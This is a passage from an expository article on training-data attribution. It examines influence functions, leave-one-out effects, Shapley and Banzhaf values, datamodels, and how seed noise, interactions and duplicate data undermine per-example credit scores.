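# Is credit to individual training examples well defined? Training randomness, group effects and redundancy in data attribution

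## What does attributing a model's output to a training example mean?

Training-data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from and assigns each example, or group of examples, a share in that behaviour. Developers use it to debug models and choose better data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also mentions credit and compensation for the data's rights holders. For that purpose, it matters a good deal whether the shares are well defined.

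Most of the field defines a training example's share of the credit for an output counterfactually. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change if one training point had been missing. This question involves comparing the actual model with a hypothetical one trained without that point, so its meaning depends on how we define a training run and what we measure in the resulting model.

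### Training runs and measurements

A model's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. A training run starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct one. A language model's loss on a passage is large when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the batch's loss rises fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Randomness comes mainly from the initial weights and the order of the data. A seed, the starting number for the program's random-number generator, fixes both.

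The measurement is a single number read off the trained model. It is often the loss on one test example, but it can also be the raw score a classifier gives to one answer (a logit) or the accuracy on a whole test set. The choice can change how training examples rank. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a classifier of clothing pictures that was small enough for them to compute effects exactly. They ranked the training examples by their effect on the test loss and again by their effect on a logit, and the two rankings differed significantly. Rankings also differed significantly between removing an example and giving it extra weight. Because the effects were exact, these differences came from how each effect was defined and not from approximation error.

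It therefore helps to define the attribution target, the exact quantity that an attribution score should estimate, before judging the estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target from the approximation as a major lesson of recent work in the field.

### The subset function and the leave-one-out effect

Let D be the full training set, with N examples, and S any subset of it. The subset function v(S) gives the measurement for a model trained on S alone. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) likewise combines training and evaluation into one function of the data. Knowing v would show how removing any group of examples changes the measurement, but v has 2ᴺ values and each requires a training run. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images, 2ᴺ has about fifteen thousand digits.

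The leave-one-out effect uses just two of those values. For example k it is

v(D∖k) − v(D),

where D∖k is the training set without k. If the measurement is a loss, a positive effect means that the model does worse without the example, so the example was helping. Some authors subtract the other way round: Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, write the value of an example as the performance lost when it goes. They also stress that such a value is never a property of the example alone, since it depends on the learning algorithm, on the performance metric and on the rest of the data.

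Computing every leave-one-out effect for CIFAR-10 takes 50,001 training runs. That is conceivable for a small image classifier but infeasible for a large language model, so most practical work estimates these effects.

### The influence function

Suppose that the training loss is the average L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Suppose also that L is smooth and strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training finds this point whatever the seed. Removal is all or nothing, while calculus needs a quantity that varies continuously. The derivation in Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore subtracts an adjustable amount ε of example k's loss:

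L(θ) − ε ℓₖ(θ).

At ε = 0 the example has its full weight. At ε = 1/N its term has vanished from the average, and the lowest point is exactly the model trained without it. (The remaining terms still carry the factor 1/N instead of 1/(N − 1), but multiplying a function by a positive constant does not move its minimum.) Write θ(ε) for the lowest point at each value of ε. The gradient is zero there:

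∇L(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ(0), which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. By the implicit function theorem, if H is invertible then θ(ε) moves smoothly as ε grows from zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives

H θ′(0) − ∇ℓₖ(θ(0)) = 0, and so θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ(0)).

The chain rule carries this rate of change over to the measurement m(θ). A step of length 1/N along the tangent then yields the estimate:

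v(D∖k) − v(D) ≈ (1/N) ∇m(θ(0))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ(0)).

This first-order estimate is called the influence function, though strictly the name refers to the derivative before it is multiplied by the step of 1/N. Koh and Liang add weight to the example rather than remove it, so their derivative has a minus sign. Removal is then a step of −1/N, which gives the same estimate.

The gradient of ℓₖ describes how example k pulls on the weights; it is close to zero for an example that the model already fits perfectly. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other examples, which keep the weights from moving far in directions where the loss curves steeply. The gradient of m converts the movement of the weights into a change in the measurement. All three factors come from one trained model, with no retraining.

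In the convex case the estimate works very well. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, which meets the assumptions, on 55,000 handwritten digits. For one test image that the model misclassified, they picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained without each in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. But in that test they continued from the already trained weights after each removal, so the comparison left out any differences that retraining from scratch would have caused.

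Neural networks seldom meet the assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues note that their loss surfaces are often flat or curved downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train the networks to convergence. They also note that the standard fixes, which make H invertible again, shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the same algebra holds at any strict local minimum, not only at a single global one, and predicts how that minimum shifts. The formula does not predict whether a new training run would end up in the same minimum.

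### Four numbers

A simple example is a model with one weight θ and four training examples, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. Let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 6. Let the measurement m be θ itself. Then ∇m = 1, H = 1 and the gradient of the loss on x at θ = 6 is 6 − x, so the estimated effect of removing x is (6 − x)/4. Removing x changes the mean to (24 − x)/3, so the exact effect is (24 − x)/3 − 6 = (6 − x)/3.

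| Number removed | New mean | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | +1.33 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 6.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly, but every nonzero estimate is a quarter too small because the formula keeps the curvature of the loss fixed at 1. Taking weight ε away from an example lowers the curvature to 1 − ε, which puts the true minimum at (6 − εx)/(1 − ε). For the mean of N numbers, the estimates are too small by a fraction 1/N, which is negligible when N is 50,000.

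To estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, we subtract ε times the sum of their losses. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and H⁻¹ is the same for every example, so the estimated group effect is the sum of the individual estimated effects. This additivity holds by construction, whatever the data look like. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *TRAK* that a first-order approximation in the weights on the examples is equivalent to assuming additivity.

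Removing 2 and 4 together raises the mean from 6 to 9, an effect of +3. The estimates for the two add up to only +1.50, and even the exact leave-one-out effects add up to only +2. The difference of 1 between +2 and +3 is an interaction, the part of a group effect that the members' separate effects do not account for. It arises because removing one example changes the effect of removing the other. Once 2 is gone, removing 4 raises the mean by 1.67 instead of 0.67.

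For a mean, the sum of the influence estimates falls short of the group effect by exactly the fraction of the data removed, so by 1% when 1% is removed and by 20% when 20% is removed. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also found that estimates for neural networks were less accurate when more data was removed. Their first-order predictions were nearly perfect when they dropped a random 1% of the data but worse at 20%, and they attributed the decline to curvature.

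### Scores from many subsets

Another approach is to learn v(S) from samples, without using derivatives. A datamodel is a simple function fitted to predict the measurement given which examples were in the training set. A linear datamodel has one coefficient per example and predicts v(S) as a constant plus the sum of the coefficients of the examples in S. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 to fit these coefficients.

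Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests any method's scores in a similar way. One draws random subsets of a fixed size, retrains the model on each, adds up the scores of each subset's members, and takes the rank correlation between these sums and the measurements from the retrained models. An LDS of 1 means that the sums and the measurements rank the subsets in the same order. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports scores of 0.43 to 0.50 for influence functions in its four image-classification settings. Since the prediction is always a sum, a low LDS can come from bad scores or from effects that do not add.

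Two more quantities come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint reward among players. Both start from the marginal effect of adding example k to a subset S that doesn't contain it, v(S ∪ k) − v(S). The leave-one-out effect is the negative of this marginal effect when S is the set of all other examples.

The Shapley value is a weighted average of k's marginal effects over every subset that k could join. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) explains that the weights make each subset size count equally. Ghorbani and Zou argue that the Shapley value is fair because, up to a constant factor, it is the only rule that gives nothing to an example that never changes the result, gives equal value to two examples that contribute equally to every subset, and, when the performance score is a sum of several scores, gives each example the sum of its values under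 those scores.

The Banzhaf value is the average over all 2ᴺ⁻¹ subsets without k, counting each equally. Most of the total weight falls on subsets with about half of the data, because most subsets are about that size.

### What the definition takes for granted

All of this treats v(D) as a number, which requires each dataset to produce a single model. This holds for the mean of four numbers but not for a neural network, because the initial weights and the batches are random, so a second run on the same data generally ends in different weights. Suppose one run labels a blurred photograph "cat" and the next labels it "dog". Someone who removed a training picture between the two runs would credit that picture with the change, even if the second run would have labeled the photograph "dog" with that picture included.

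Summing the shares of several examples makes sense only if their separate effects add up to the effect of the group. Suppose a model can answer a question only if its training data included both a document that names a company's founder and a document that gives the founder's birthplace. Let the measurement be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Removing either document lowers the measurement by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the group effect.

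An example can also matter and still have a leave-one-out effect of zero, if other training examples can substitute for it. Suppose the training set contains two exact copies of the only page that states some fact, and one copy is enough for the model to learn it. Removing either copy changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, yet the model would not know the fact if both were removed. Substitutes need not be copies. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed constructions like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the language models still learned the construction from related phrases that remained.

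## How does removing one example compare with changing the seed?

The measurement v(D, r) on a neural network depends on both the training data D and the seed r. Over many seeds, it has a mean and a standard deviation σ, which we call the seed noise. We can naturally replace the leave-one-out effect with δ, the change in that mean when we remove example k.

If we train one model with k and one without it, each with its own seed, the observed difference is δ plus noise from the two runs, with a combined standard deviation of about 1.4σ. If δ is a tenth of σ, the observed difference has the right sign only 53% of the time. Whether retraining can detect an example's effect therefore depends on the ratio of δ to σ.

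### Where the randomness comes from

The seed of an image classifier fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches, and usually also the random flips and shifts applied to the training images as data augmentation. Hardware adds differences that the seed does not control. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel units and can combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Because it rounds after every addition, a different order can change the last digits of the total.

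A tiny change early in training can alter a model's predictions almost as much as changing the seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one model of each pair by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the two models disagreed on 5.14% of the test images on average, compared with 5.19% for models with different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. The experiment replicated work by Summers and Dinneen (2021), who had changed a single bit in the starting weights.

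Because training amplifies small differences, the effects of different sources of randomness do not add up. When Jordan trained for 64 passes and varied only the initial weights, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 when the data order and augmentation varied as well. After a single pass, any one source gave clearly less variation than all three together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same pattern for a language model with 300 million weights. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to tell the three figures apart.

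Removing a training example is also a small change to a run. If the example would have appeared in an early batch, training can amplify this change in the same way, almost regardless of what the example contains.

### How much the outputs vary

Jordan ran one standard CIFAR-10 training recipe 60,000 times. Test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Almost none of this variation came from real differences in quality between the trained models. The runs that did best on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other half, and the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar images was only 0.033 points.

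Predictions on single images were far less stable. One test image got the right label in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Both were right in 21.8%, almost exactly the 22.0% expected if the two outcomes were independent. When errors on different images are nearly independent, their variation between runs largely cancels in an average over 10,000 images, so accuracy looks steady. Attribution usually concerns a single output, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

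In language models, too, individual answers vary more across seeds than overall accuracy does. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and the same collection of English text. Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5 between models that differed only in their seed. A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

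Two of the ten largest models were outliers whose loss spiked during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) confirms that the probabilities these two models assigned to text were unusually far from those of the other seeds. Such outliers can make an average over a few runs unreliable, because one bad run can move the average more than removing any single document would.

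Seed noise may shrink as models get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Late in training, the larger models' probabilities converged again, but the smaller models' never did. Convergence was more reliable for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words. This is a problem for attribution, because questions about where a model learned a fact tend to concern names and other content words.

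Larger models can still vary considerably between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, and substantial differences remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights varied. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a whole extra phase of training on artificial data in models with 3 billion weights. Its measured effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds, while the models trained without the extra phase differed from one another by 1.6 points. In each category of downstream task, however, the effect had the same sign for all three seeds.

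So σ depends heavily on what is measured. An extreme case is certified robustness, the share of inputs for which one can prove that small disturbances will not change the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds. In an earlier study with 50 seeds, the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset, was 0.1%. Results also vary between runs of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this variation was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from using only 1,000 benchmark questions.

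### Varying the seed and the data separately

None of these studies removed a single example, but Hyland and Tople (2019) did something very close in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They were interested in privacy. If the seed changes a model more than any one person's record does, the randomness might help hide whether that person was in the data.

They trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on four datasets, in thousands of runs. To vary the data, they replaced one example with a fixed stand-in, so two runs with the same seed had identical batches except where that example would have appeared. They then measured the distance between the final weights of pairs of models that differed in one example, in the seed, or in both.

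Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing one example. For logistic regression on images of planes and birds, the published figures imply a typical distance of about 0.84 between seeds, while the largest distance from changing an example was 0.057. For the neural network on the same images, the two figures are roughly 14 and 4.8. Changing both the seed and the example produced distances similar to those from changing the seed alone. In a few cases, one example mattered about as much as the seed, and Hyland and Tople suspected that this happened when the example appeared near the start of training.

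Distances between weights can overstate the seed's effect on outputs. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, can change the weights a lot without changing any output. This problem doesn't apply to the logistic regressions, which have no hidden units. They have a single best solution, and the seed mattered because training stopped near it rather than exactly on it. Still, the study shows only that the seed's effect on the weights dominates the effect of removing one example. To assign credit, we need to compare the two effects on a measurement such as the loss on a test example.

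### Leave-one-out effects on test images

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the effect of removing one training image with the effect of changing the seed. They used tiny datasets so that they could examine every pair of a training image and a test image. One dataset had 150 training and 900 test images of handwritten digits from three MNIST classes, or 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, or 250,000 pairs. They removed an image by multiplying its loss by zero, which left it in its batch but stopped it from affecting the weights.

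The experiment used ten training runs with the image and ten without it. Each run supplied five models, one saved after each of the last five passes through the data, so each arm had 50 models. In one version of the experiment, the ten runs had different initial weights. In the other, they shared initial weights but differed in how the images were shuffled into batches. For each pair of training image and test image, a t-test compared the test image's loss in the two arms. Its p-value is meant to be the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect on average. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs.

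| Network | What varied | MNIST, 150 images | CIFAR-10, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | Batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | Initial weights | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer | Batches | 0.786 | 0.777 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often obscures the effect of a single training image, that the initial weights contribute more of this noise than the batches do, and that the problem is worse in larger models. Some pairs had low p-values in every experiment with the convolutional networks, but almost none did with the vision transformer. They recommend trusting attributions only for low-noise pairs.

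The evidence on model size is weaker than it looks because the paper is inconsistent about what varied in the three-layer experiment. The main comparison lists the batches, which would mean that adding a layer raised the MNIST figure from 0.025 to 0.370. The complete list of experiments gives the initial weights instead. If that list is right, as the table above assumes, the three-layer results should be compared with 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, and the extra layer made almost no difference.

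The vision transformer differs in more than size. It started from pretrained weights, and only small added modules were trainable, with slightly fewer trainable weights than the three-layer network had. (There is also an inconsistency in the figure of 0.487, which appears as 0.623 in two of the paper's other tables.)

Training-set size had no simple effect either. On MNIST with varied initial weights, the mean p-value was 0.058 with 30 training images, 0.714 with 90 and 0.331 with 150. With the full 60,000 images, it was 0.761 across a sample of 1,000 pairs.

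The noise also affected methods that estimate the effect without retraining. Influence functions had mean p-values of 0.352 on MNIST and 0.575 on CIFAR-10 when the initial weights varied. A method based on the angle between two gradients looked much steadier, with values of 0.003 and 0.356, but Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence because the effects themselves varied more. In the MNIST setting for which they show correlations in the main text, no method's average score correlated with the average effect measured by retraining. When they mislabelled 10% of the training images and used attribution scores to find them, the share they found varied widely with the model that supplied the scores.

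### Does the t-test hold up?

The test pairs each of the 50 models in one arm with each of the 50 in the other and treats the 2,500 differences as independent, but they aren't, because each model appears in 50 of them. For two arms of 50 independent models, the standard error of the difference in means is √2σ/√50, or 0.2σ. The test's formula gives √2σ/50, or 0.028σ, which is seven times too small. The five checkpoints from each run also resemble each other. If each run counts as only one observation, the formula's standard error is about sixteen times too small.

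When there is no effect, a calibrated test gives a mean p-value of 0.5, because every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With the errors just described and independent arms, the mean would be between 0.04 and 0.09 even with no effect. The value of 0.025 for MNIST is therefore poor evidence for the paper's claim that almost every training image in MNIST consistently influences every test image.

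The formula can also make the standard error too large, because it ignores that the two arms share their initial weights. Part of the noise is therefore common to both arms and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The standard error was evidently too large in several settings, because the mean p-value was above 0.5. A calibrated test would have a mean p-value of 0.5 if there were no effect and a lower mean if there were one.

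Even if the p-value is flawed as a probability, it still shows the size of the difference, because it is a fixed function of the mean difference divided by the seed noise. A p-value of 0.692 corresponds to a difference of 0.4 of the formula's standard errors, or about 0.011 of the standard deviation between models. If the experiment used the published formula, removing a typical CIFAR-10 training image shifted the average loss on a test image by about that much. High p-values are therefore still good evidence that an effect is small compared with seed noise, but low ones do not reliably identify which pairs to trust.

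The finding about initial weights and batches is less certain. Jordan found that varying either one alone produces the full variation once training is long enough, so a difference between them may appear only in short training runs.

### How many runs would be enough?

Suppose we train n models with the example and n without it, all with independent seeds. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the usual 5% level calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true shift must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

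n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16 σ²/δ².

Detecting a shift of a tenth of the seed noise therefore takes 1,600 runs per arm. Detecting a shift of 0.011σ, the size inferred above for CIFAR-10, takes about 130,000. Someone who wants to test many examples can train one very large full-data arm and reuse it, which halves the number of runs for each removed example.

For Jordan's image with the 36.2% success rate, σ is 0.48 if the measurement is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. Detecting a training image whose removal lowers the success rate by five percentage points takes about 1,500 runs per arm, and detecting a drop of one point takes about 37,000.

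The influence function contains a factor of 1/N, so the effect of an ordinary example is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training set. If σ stays the same, the number of runs needed to detect it grows as N². The table starts from an effect of σ/10 with 500 examples.

| Training examples | Shift δ | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | σ/10 | 1,600 |
| 5,000 | σ/100 | 160,000 |
| 50,000 | σ/1,000 | 16,000,000 |

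Not every example follows this rule. If only one training example constrains the weights in some direction, the curvature of the average loss in that direction is proportional to 1/N. The inverse Hessian in the influence function then cancels the factor of 1/N, so the effect of removing that example need not shrink as N grows. For instance, a picture unlike any other in the training set could keep a large effect on a test picture that resembles it.

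Comparing whole datasets is much easier than measuring the effect of one example. *ReScraper* (2026) trained language models with 400 million weights on two differently cleaned collections of web text, using five seeds for each. Average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and the worst seed on the better collection beat the best seed on the other. The difference is more than three times σ, so by the formula, only about two runs per arm are needed. Removing larger groups of examples is one way to get an effect larger than the noise. For the largest models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes even estimating σ from repeated training runs as too expensive.

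### Noisy or broken?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". On their account, removing an example does change the distribution of trained models, but by so little that it takes many runs to see it. Even a perfect prediction of the average shift will therefore correlate poorly with the result of a single retraining, or with an average of a few. They report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. Earlier studies had reported that influence functions fail to predict the result of leave-one-out retraining, which some readers took as a sign that the method does not work for neural networks. In a conference poster, Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute those failures to too few samples.

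The calculation above supports the first half of this reply. The average shift δ exists for every example, however small it is, and a low correlation with a few retrained models is weak evidence about whether a method estimates δ correctly. But the calculation also shows that if δ is σ/1,000, checking the estimate for one example would take millions of runs, so nobody will ever directly check the estimates for most examples in a large training set.

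A well-defined δ also doesn't explain why one particular model gave its answer. If removing a document lowers the average probability of an answer by a hundredth of σ, the seed affects the probability in any one run far more than the document does. Being able to estimate the average doesn't show that it is the right quantity to ask about.

### Sharing runs among examples

Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), used the same runs to estimate the effect of every example. They trained many models, each on a random 70% of the training set. For each example, they took the average measurement over the models trained with it and subtracted the average over the models trained without it. The other examples and the seed vary at random in both groups, so their influence averages out.

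With 4,000 such models and a training set of 50,000, each example is in about 2,800 of the subsets and missing from the other 1,200. If τ is the standard deviation of the measurement across these models, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of τ√(1/2,800 + 1/1,200), or 0.035τ. By the same reasoning as before, the 4,000 runs are enough to detect a shift of about τ/10 for any of the 50,000 examples. Separate leave-one-out experiments with the same sensitivity would take 1,600 runs for each example, or 80 million in all.

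The method saves runs by using each one to estimate the effects of many examples. Each run is no more informative about a single example than before, and τ is normally larger than σ because the subsets differ as well as the seeds. An effect of τ/1,000 is still too small to detect. Testing so many examples also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about 2,500 of the 50,000 would look significant for a given test image even if none had any effect. The method is best at finding large effects. When the measurement is 1 or 0, τ is at most 0.5, so a training picture that raises the chance of a correct label by 15 percentage points has an effect of more than eight standard errors.

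The averaging also changes what is measured. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing an example from the full training set, while the subset average measures the example's average contribution to a random 70% of that set. The two can differ even without any noise. Suppose a fact appears only on two identical copies of a page, and one copy is enough for the model to learn it. Each copy then has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In the random subsets, the other copy is missing 30% of the time, and in those cases the first copy determines whether the model learns the fact. The subset average therefore gives each copy a credit of 0.3.

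## Do different training runs pick out the same influential examples?

Few people have the compute for thousands of training runs, so most lists of attribution scores come from a single trained model. Retraining the model on the same data with another seed gives a second list. If the top examples differ between the lists, the seed partly determines which examples a user deletes or pays for. Even when the lists agree, the scores in both can be wrong.

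### Comparing two lists

A simple check is to take the k highest-scoring examples from each of two runs and count how many appear in both lists. Some papers report this count as a fraction of k, and others report the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared examples divided by the number that appear in at least one list. Two top-ten lists with five examples in common have an overlap of 50% but a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 (five out of fifteen). Two unrelated rankings will share about 10% of their top 10% by chance. The cut-off also matters, because a tiny change can swap the tenth and eleventh examples when their scores are nearly equal.

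Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole order, including the many examples that have little influence. Suppose two runs rank 1,000 examples, agree exactly on the top ten and put the other 990 in random order. Their rank correlation is about 0.03. If the two rankings are instead identical except that the top ten examples swap places with the next ten, the rank correlation is above 0.999, but the top-ten lists have no examples in common. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, so a few extreme scores can dominate it.

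The coefficient of variation is calculated separately for each example, by dividing the standard deviation of its score across runs by the absolute value of its mean score. Scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 have a coefficient of 0.2. Scores of 0.01, −0.01 and 0.015 differ much less but have a coefficient of 2.6, because their mean is close to zero. Adding 1 to every score would not change any rankings, but it would cut the second coefficient to 0.013. This makes the coefficient a poor way to compare methods whose scores have different zero points.

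These measures can give very different impressions of the same data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares sets of weights on 75 features across seeds. The seed changes only which 2,000 prompts the evaluation uses. The weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and 77–80% of them had the same sign. Yet the top-five lists shared between two and four features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.25 to 0.67).

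### Early doubts about influence functions

The early debate was about whether influence estimates were accurate, rather than whether they agreed between runs. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence functions with the result of removing examples and retraining. For a tiny network on the Iris dataset (measurements of 150 flowers), the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.22 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The correlation also varied between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 in one small network.

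The retraining results were themselves an unreliable standard. To save time, Basu and colleagues continued training from the already trained weights after each removal instead of starting again. On ImageNet, when they trained for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. They noted that such changes can outweigh the effect of removing an image.

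Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each type of network in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They found no significant effect of width or depth on the accuracy of influence estimates, and attributed the conflict with Basu and colleagues partly to the earlier work's lack of repetition. Accuracy did fall sharply as networks grew on larger datasets, but they suspected that the retraining test was at fault. When they continued training on MNIST after removing an example, the test loss fluctuated, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum, a change that influence functions aren't designed to predict. They also showed that two sets of estimates can have the same rank correlation with retraining results (0.85) even when one set is close to those results and the other is far off. These findings weaken the evidence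 that influence functions fail in deep networks, but they don't show that influence functions work there.

### The same method on two runs

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks to tell apart two handwritten digits (1,000 training images) or two handwritten letters (about 800). They used each attribution method to score every training image for each of 200 test images, then compared that method's scores across pairs of models that differed only in their initial weights.

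Besides influence functions, the study tested four methods that need less computation. Two compare the gradients of the training and test examples at the end of training, one by their dot product and the other by the cosine of the angle between them. TracIn adds up such dot products over checkpoints saved during training, weighted by the learning rate. Representer point selection multiplies the similarity of the two examples in the network's last hidden layer by how badly the model fits the training example.

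| Method | Pearson correlation, digits | Top-tenth overlap, digits | Pearson correlation, letters | Top-tenth overlap, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 18.8% | 0.008 | 11.6% |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 26.1% | 0.000 | 26.8% |
| TracIn | 0.782 | 55.8% | 0.791 | 63.0% |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 62.5% | 0.628 | 63.7% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 59.1% | 0.617 | 63.4% |
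| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 55.4% | 0.963 | 34.6% |

Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all of these methods extremely sensitive to the initial weights. That is a fair description of influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, but the other methods are less sensitive. Their scores correlate well across runs, though a third or more of the top examples change. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only six pairs of models. For leave-one-out retraining on digits, the Pearson correlation was 0.043 when only the initial weights differed, and 0.238 in a separate set of 50 pairs that differed in both initial weights and data order. Varying the data order as well should not raise agreement, so the difference is probably mostly noise.

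Two results in the table look odd. Influence function scores have almost no correlation between runs, but their top tenths overlap more than the 10% expected by chance. This could happen if the same unusual images get large scores in every run but the signs of those scores change. The gradient cosine on letters has a nearly perfect correlation but an overlap of only 34.6%, probably because there are only two classes. If training images of the same letter as the test image score positive in every run, and images of the other letter score negative, the correlation is high even when the order within each letter changes a lot.

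### Swapping two examples

A much smaller change than a new seed can also change the scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1 in the data order between runs. One of these images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Over many shuffles of the data, the sets of top-scoring examples had a low average Jaccard similarity for influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (which works with compressed gradients).

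How much training runs disagree about the most influential examples depends on the experiment. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard varied only the data order, the top 10% of training examples ranked by TracIn overlapped by 79% between runs on digits, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.65.

Panda and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B three times with different seeds. They had added 100 instructions with biased answers to the training data, 50 about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. They compared LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models, with f-INE, their own score based on a statistical test. Averaged over all training examples, the coefficient of variation was 64% lower for f-INE. Since the two scores have different scales and zero points, that figure alone doesn't show that f-INE gives more stable rankings. f-INE was also better at finding the planted examples. Its top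 20% contained more than 60% of the biased Biden instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking.

A score that changes with the data order may still be correct. The network may learn most of what it needs to recognize a 1 from the first picture of one, and less from the second. If so, the first picture did have more influence in that run. Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) defend this view in *Responsibility*. Their method records how much each example changes each weight during training, and they expect it to pick out different examples in every run. They consider this a strength because the scores reflect how a particular model came about. On this view, disagreement between runs is a problem only when someone uses the scores beyond the run that produced them, for instance to choose data for the next model.

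### Stable scores can be wrong

The gradient cosine has the steadiest scores in the table above, as measured by Pearson correlation. Nguyen and colleagues observed the same steadiness and interpreted it as overconfidence. Logistic regression shows how a score can be steadier than the effect it is meant to estimate.

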